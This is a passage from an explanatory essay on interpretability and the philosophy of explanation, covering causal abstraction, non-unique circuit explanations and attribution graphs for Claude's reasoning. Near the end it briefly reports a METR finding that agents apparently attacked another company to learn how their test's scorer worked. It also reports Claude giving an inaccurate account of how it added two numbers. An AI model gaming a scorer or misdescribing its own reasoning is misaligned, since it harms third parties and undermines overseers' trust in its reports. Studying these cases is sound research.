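The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. An explanation passed only if changing a step of the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way. Both passed, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. Unlike in the barometer case, these interventions did not single out one explanation, because researchers could choose which neurons corresponded to which step.

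When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had just one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2 per cent did under the second.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so many rival explanations can fit it. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number. But the problem doesn't seem confined to XOR. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly in the last few layers alone. They also doubt that simplicity can decide which explanation is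 right, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation because it has one extra neuron.

One response is that explanations needn't be unique as long as people can use them to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues cite van Fraassen for this view, although his account is about context, not usefulness. The response is weaker than it looks, because two explanations can give the same predictions on every test so far but different ones on the next, and a user then needs to know which is right.

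### Matching an algorithm to a network

A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two always give the same answer. Suppose someone claims that the addition network first computes the sum and then scores the answers using only that sum. In the algorithm, we can start with 50 and 80, replace their sum with the sum of 10 and 20, and get 30. In the network, we can run 50 and 80, patch in the activations that are supposed to represent the sum of 10 and 20, and check whether it answers 30. In practice, researchers test a sample of these swaps and report how often the algorithm and the network agree.

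A step of the algorithm may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into an equally long list of new numbers. For example, if the sum of two neurons' activations, x and y, represents something, the map can replace them with x + y and x − y. The researcher swaps x + y, leaves x − y alone, and converts both back into activations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each step, so the map has to supply that information.

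Most researchers use linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one, as sentences can.
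2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The proof covers only swaps of values that some input could have produced, which are the swaps researchers usually make. In outline, the second assumption means that the activations determine exactly which inputs went into a swap, and therefore what the algorithm would answer. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give that answer, and the map sends the swap to those activations.

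Schoolchildren add units and tens separately. If the addition network meets the assumptions, there is a map under which it does this too, although Nanda and colleagues found nothing like this in the network. A perfect clock would violate the second assumption, because 50 + 80 and 65 + 65 would leave identical activations once it had added the angles. In a real network, slight differences probably remain, and a complicated enough map can use them even if the network barely does.

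### A perfect match with random weights

Sutter and colleagues trained some maps, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tried to match Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters to an algorithm that first checks the order of the names and then picks the name accordingly.

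With a complex non-linear map, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly, even when their weights were random. These models can't do the task, so they can't be using the algorithm to do it. The largest model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the non-linear map the algorithm matched it almost perfectly throughout training. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. These results go beyond the proof, which assumes that the network performs the task.

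The choice of map also affected conclusions about where in a network a computation happens. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, certain intermediate results appeared much harder to find in the third layer than in the first when the maps were linear, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

The maps worked on sentences that the researchers had not used in training, but the match became poor when those sentences also contained new names. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way of reading the model.

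### Maps and relevance relations

The proof resembles the objection that van Fraassen's unlimited relevance relation lets the Danube explain Kennedy's death, although neither Sutter and colleagues nor van Fraassen's critics draw this comparison. Without a limit on the alignment map, a researcher can construct one that connects a network with an algorithm it doesn't use. Both definitions place no limit on the relation that largely determines what satisfies them, and the obvious remedy is to restrict that relation.

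The two cases differ in three ways. Kitcher's argument works for any two truths, while Sutter and colleagues need their five assumptions. A relation consisting of a single listed pair can't turn out to be wrong, but an alignment map makes predictions about new inputs, and in the experiment those predictions failed on new names. Most importantly, the Danube has no causal influence on when anyone dies, but a swap made through an alignment map changes what the network answers. So even an unrestricted map describes genuine interventions, but it gives no reason to think that the network follows the algorithm when nobody is intervening.

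*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the proof to another philosophical debate, about whether a loose definition of computing would mean that almost any physical object runs almost any program. Philosophers had hoped to prevent this by requiring the object's causes and effects to match the program's. Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that this requirement is not enough without limits on how the two are matched.

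### Restricting the maps

The simplest limit is to allow only linear maps. Nanda and colleagues' explanation seems to meet this limit, since they found the cosine and sine of each sum along directions in the neurons' activations. The limit also excludes the perfect matches with random models. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly, and a researcher who allows only linear maps would miss these. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that linear maps give the more truthful picture in their own experiment, because the match improves as the model's performance does. They admit that they can't turn this into a proper argument, and linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm better than the model performed the task.

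Another option is to require that a map work on inputs quite unlike those used to find it. This test can expose a bad map, as the failure with new names shows, but a map that passes could still fail on another kind of input.

Neither restriction would make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to neurons, without a map that mixes neurons, and still found 159 matches. Restricting the maps rules out some algorithms, but several may still fit.

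### Stating the assumptions

If the evidence identifies an explanation only under certain assumptions, researchers could at least state them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who makes a causal claim about a network's insides should list the assumptions the claim needs, test at least one, and say what would follow if they were false. Economists already expect this of one another. When researchers patch a network to find a circuit, for example, they usually assume that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant route. A large effect on the output doesn't test this assumption.

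Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five treated a good score on some test as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three more did so in part.

They then had two people code 30 papers independently. Again, none had a section on assumptions. Either 19 or 26 put a test score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed on this question for 77 per cent of the papers, but Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.43. Kappa was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. Another coder who went through the papers agreed even less with the earlier results.

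The count of zero out of 30, which Lin and Liu regard as their firmest result, is weaker than it looks because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. An abstract would rarely mention a section on assumptions even if the paper had one. The audit of ten papers is better evidence because it included a search of the main text. But as Lin and Liu acknowledge, the audit can't show how common the omission is in the field, because they chose the papers deliberately and a single person coded them.

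Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also want researchers to match their claims to their evidence. Removing a circuit can show how its removal affects a model's answers to certain prompts, but it can't rule out other circuits that could explain the behaviour. They think evidence usually identifies a group of explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, a new kind of experiment can separate explanations that earlier ones could not.

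### Comparing networks without interpreting them

If several explanations fit, asking whether two networks have the same explanation may be more useful than asking which explanation is correct. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to determine this without describing the explanation. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

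To apply it, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter to the behaviour. They then compare internal activations by measuring how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. In each round, they check for both networks whether it is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. If the two work in the same way, this should happen about half the time, since nothing distinguishes a variant from the other network. If they work differently, it should happen every time. With s the number of times it happens in n rounds, the score is

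congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

In the first case, s is about n and the score is close to 1. In the second, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted, and each had 100 variants. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also seems to reflect degrees of similarity.

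They also compared language models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had found that Pythia models use one circuit for this and GPT-2 models use another. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families. If such results hold up, a researcher could interpret a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

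The method still depends on some of the choices it was meant to avoid. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts don't matter, and for this they relied on circuits other researchers had found. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that another search might have produced different circuits. The comparison of activations also relies on linear maps, so it could miss a similarity that only a non-linear map would reveal. Even when the score is high, someone still has to interpret one of the networks to explain how either works.

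## Why a language model answers "Austin"

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But the model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. As with the networks that add, we can't tell from the right answer which method produced it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside the model and found evidence of both methods.

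### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method they used. A transformer consists mainly of attention components, which move information between token positions, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. The researchers trained a second program, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the neuron layers using features instead of single neurons. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features, of which only a tiny fraction are active at any one token.

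Researchers can put the transcoder in place of the neuron layers and run the result by itself. On a smaller, 18-layer model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original for about half of the test prompts, which excluded those the original got wrong or was very confident about. This is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers make two adjustments for each prompt. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values in the original run.

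The adjusted version gives exactly the same output as the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones.

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the influence of one feature on another is easy to calculate. A feature with activation a, connected to a later feature by a weight w, contributes a × w to it, and the later feature's total input is

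a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ.

Suppose a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 from a feature that promotes names of capitals, and 0.3 from an error node (the figures are invented). Its total input is 3.5, and the Texas feature supplies 57 per cent of that. An attribution graph shows such contributions as arrows leading from the prompt, through the features, to the answer.

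Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts of the graph that influence the answer least. The researchers then label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals, and this group and the Texas features both promote "Austin". Arrows also run straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

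The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features promoting capitals hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features promoting capitals, Claude continued with something that wasn't a capital.

If the prompt mentions Oakland instead of Dallas, the model answers "Sacramento", and the graph has California features in place of the Texas ones. The researchers also ran the Dallas prompt with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, and the model again answered "Sacramento".

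With the swap, researchers answer one of Woodward's what-if questions for this particular prompt. They can run a network on the same sentence as often as they like and change one thing each time, whereas nobody could rerun the mayor's life without syphilis.

The way Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the model calls for some caution. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation, a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Their technique also holds part of the network fixed, so some effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph. They therefore rely mostly on what happens to the model's answer.

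### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes influence other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. This did little harm in the Dallas example. In another example, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled letters and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

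Researchers measure the gap with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that travels only through features, without passing through an error node. The completeness score also gives credit for partly explained paths. With ten million features, the replacement score averaged 0.61 and the completeness score 0.80. Simplifying a graph lowers the scores further. For one prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. So unlike the cave-man with the ink bottle, researchers can choose how incomplete an explanation to give and know roughly how much it leaves out.

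Fixing the attention patterns leaves a different kind of gap. If a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph shows that Claude chose "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why it drew on that word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this omission makes their graphs essentially useless.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even in those cases they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The Dallas case is good evidence that a language model can reason in two steps internally, but it doesn't show how often models do so.

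### Later improvements

Most of the later work deals with attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention component scores each pair of positions by multiplying information from the two. If qᵢ and kⱼ are the activations of features at the two positions, the score is, apart from some leftover terms,

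the sum of qᵢ × kⱼ × wᵢⱼ over all pairs of features,

where wᵢⱼ measures how strongly that pair attracts attention. In the Aunt Sally example, the important components were looking for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what those components could find at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and suggested typical names for aunts.

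This fills much of the gap. But more attention to one position means less for the others, and the method has no automatic way to show why the others received less. The researchers also had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of all the attention components to get the effect, probably because the remaining components compensate when only a few change.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits attention scores into contributions from features, and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training GPT-2 further so that fewer positions interact. It reports that 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions were then needed to account for 90 per cent of the influence. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they explain the retrained model rather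 than the original. The graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still treat the attention patterns as fixed, which leaves those patterns unexplained.

Progress on the error nodes has been slower. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduces a transcoder that distributes its active features more flexibly across layers. Over 100 prompts, it scored 0.04 higher for replacement and 0.008 higher for completeness than a version with a separate limit on active features for each layer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to reduce the manual work of grouping features.

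In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the model's own neurons instead of using a transcoder, which avoids errors from an imperfect copy. They gave the puzzle about cities, states and capitals to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They found that small groups of neurons carried out single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and that adjusting these neurons could change the answer. This makes it less likely that the Texas step was a by-product of the transcoder, though the evidence comes from a different model.

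### Rather than Dallas, Sacramento or a refusal

"Why did the model answer 'Austin'?" leaves the contrast class open, and the graph contains material for more than one answer.

If someone asks why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Dallas", a word already in the prompt, the features that promote capitals explain this, because without them the model doesn't name a capital. Citing the Texas features would be less helpful, since Dallas is in Texas too. But if the question is why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", the Texas features explain the answer. The capital-promoting features don't, because the Oakland prompt activates them as well. This is an application of Lipton's difference condition, in which the questioner chooses the contrast and the experiments show which features account for it.

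Researchers sometimes build the contrast into their measurements. Arora and colleagues tested whether a model continues "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", and their score was the model's preference for the first over the second. They then calculated

faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with no neurons) / (score of the whole model − score with no neurons),

where leaving a neuron out means setting it to its average value. About 200 neurons were enough for a faithfulness close to 1. A neuron that raises "are" and "is" equally doesn't affect the score, so those 200 explain why the verb is plural, but they needn't explain why the model produced a verb at all.

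It is harder to say why the model answered "Austin" rather than refusing. The model may not have refused because certain features stayed inactive, and the graphs normally show only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts to find features that could have been active.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude's responses to two people's names. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and replies that it can't find him. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, it answers basketball. They found "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin conversation made the model name a sport apparently at random. The reverse experiment worked less well, since activating the features for unknown names did not make the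 model refuse to answer about Jordan.

Applying this to Austin involves some guesswork. The Dallas prompt is a bare sentence, not part of a conversation, so the default may never have come into play. The model completed a bare sentence about Michael Batkin with "pickleball". If a user asked about Dallas in a chat, the more likely explanation would be that the known-answer features had suppressed the default. The same answer would then have different explanations depending on the form of the prompt.

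### Causes, histories and functions

Different kinds of reason can explain the same contrast. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) takes up the philosopher Ernest Nagel's distinction between deductive, probabilistic, functional and genetic explanations. A genetic explanation describes how something developed out of an earlier state.

The attribution graph gives internal causes. Someone who accepts it may still ask why the model has Texas features at all, and the answer lies in its training. Texts about Dallas often mention Texas, and a model that connects the two predicts such texts better, so the training algorithm strengthened the connection. This is plausible, but Hempel would have called it only an explanation sketch. To fill it in, someone would have to find out which texts mattered and when.

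Functions are harder to establish than causes. One of Claude's features is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is also active in references to scientific articles. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to supply the year, 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, the year changed to 1998. Anyone who had seen the feature only in explicit sums would have described its function too narrowly.

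A feature can also have a clear effect but no known function. One feature late in the network makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to produce it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

People also explain what AI systems do by citing motives. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates such systems, reported in August 2026 that a group of agents seemed to have attacked another company mainly to learn how the scorer in their test worked.

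All these explanations can be true together. Van Fraassen would say that each answers a question with a different relevance relation. That is right, but each explanation also needs its own evidence. The swap experiment supports the internal cause but does not show which texts produced it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude gets 36 + 59 right, and the graph shows two routes working in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This differs from both the method taught in school and the rotations that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network.

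When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before. The error nodes could in principle contain a hidden carrying step, but the two routes can produce 95 without one.

The model's reply gives a good reason to believe that 95 is correct, but it misdescribes how the model reached that answer. Hempel distinguished giving a reason to believe something from explaining how it came about. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model's training. The model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but it learned to add because the training algorithm adjusted its weights until the answers were right, and nothing in that process made its description match its method.

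### Letting the user specify the relation

Van Fraassen set no formal limit on the relevance relation, so his critics argued that his account would let the positions of the stars explain Kennedy's death. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, propose that the user should specify the relation before anyone writes a program to produce explanations. In their scheme, a network N takes an input X and returns f(X). The user supplies a specification R of what would count as an explanation. The designer must then build an explainer E that gives explanations of that kind, or show that no such explainer is possible.

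One of their examples is a network that classifies molecules. A chemist may want to know which part of a molecule was responsible for its classification. The relevance relation is then part to whole, and E looks for a small piece of the molecule that carries much of the information about the classification. They suggest that chemists could state more detailed requirements in the query languages already used to describe molecules. In a forensic case, the user might instead ask for arguments for and against a conclusion.

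This makes the choice of relation explicit, which is better than leaving the designer to guess. It would have helped with the Austin example, where a user could have asked for an intermediate step that changes the answer when it is replaced. Naik and Turán admit that this leaves part of the problem for the user to solve.

A user can specify the wrong thing. Someone who wants arithmetic explained in schoolbook steps would accept Claude's story about carrying the 1. Naik and Turán also require the explainer to be an accurate stand-in for the network on the input in question, but carrying meets that requirement, since it gives the right answer for 36 + 59 and every other sum. To exclude the story, the specification has to demand steps that the network actually takes, so a causal requirement, rather than the user's preferences, determines what counts as an explanation.

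### Are features real parts of the model?

People who agree that the swap changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" can still disagree about whether the model contains a Texas feature or "Texas feature" is only a convenient name for something researchers can adjust.

Lindsey and colleagues lean towards the first view. They hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in these models, as cells are in living things, though they concede that the concept of a feature is still fuzzy. Two facts support this view. They found the Texas features without deciding in advance what to look for, and changing those features changes what the original model does.

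The best objection is that the features depend on the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced narrower features. The "Texas feature" in the diagrams is a group of features that people put together by hand, and one of them responds to law and government in Texas. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are really just the network's own neurons. If so, those features are real parts of the network, but the transcoder did not reveal a new kind of part.

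Joshi and colleagues argue that the usual evidence establishes little. A set of features that reproduces a network's activations may be only one of several possible descriptions of them. A label that predicts when a feature will be active doesn't show what the feature does, and such labels can score well even on random structure. On their view, identifiability concerns which structure researchers can recover from the evidence, not which entities exist.

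A constructive empiricist could use the Texas features to predict and steer the model and to answer why-questions about it, while believing only that they give the correct results for measurements and interventions.

Van Fraassen's position fits features less well than it fits electrons. He withholds belief in electrons because nobody can observe them, but a feature is a pattern in activations, and researchers can read each activation. He might reply that researchers see only their instruments' reports of the activations. That objection applies equally to features and activations, so it gives him no special reason to doubt features. The important question is whether the network uses this pattern or some other one, and further experiments could settle that using only measurable quantities.

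### One decomposition or several

Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true decomposition, and they think both sides are asking a bad question. They recommend judging ways of dividing up a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their general position, explanatory pluralism, is that scientists often need several models that cut across one another, each suited to a different purpose. On this view, the missing "during" feature is not a problem. A researcher who wants to know whether the model is about to output "during" can group the narrow features together, and one who wants to know why it does so in a particular sentence can keep them apart. Ameisen and colleagues also expect to need features at several levels of generality.

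In the analogy with the nerve cell, anyone who accepts the ion channels can also accept the firing, because the firing consists of what the channels do. The analogy applies less clearly to neurons and transcoder features, which are two ways of dividing up the same layer and need not consist of one another. They could imply different results for the same intervention, and then at most one of them would be right, whatever the researcher's purpose. So a pluralist needs to show that her decompositions are compatible, which their usefulness for different purposes doesn't guarantee.

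### Judging by usefulness

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued for "pragmatic" interpretability, where "pragmatic" means useful rather than dependent on context. Joshi and colleagues say its supporters try to do better on measurable stand-ins for practical problems, instead of "using model internals to understand or explain behaviour". Barez and colleagues list it as one of six orientations in the field, along with "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of the mechanisms.

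A trained researcher needs an hour or two to understand the outline of one graph like that in the Dallas example, needs longer to test it, and on most prompts gets no satisfying result. If a simple detector can warn that a model is about to do something harmful, it is worth having whether or not anyone can explain how it works, just as a barometer is useful to a sailor who knows nothing about air pressure.

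But the barometer will mislead the sailor if someone carries it up a mountain, and he can foresee this only if he knows what the reading depends on. Joshi and colleagues similarly object that success on a stand-in task doesn't by itself show when that success will carry over. A detector may recognise a property accurately while attempts to steer the model by it fail. Removing a circuit may stop a behaviour on the test prompts while the circuit proves unreliable on others.

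A supporter of the pragmatic approach can answer by choosing harder and more varied tasks, and can add that if explanations help, they will improve the results. This reply is fair when researchers can test the conditions they care about. It is weaker for situations they can't set up in advance, because they then have to rely on some account of why the method worked.
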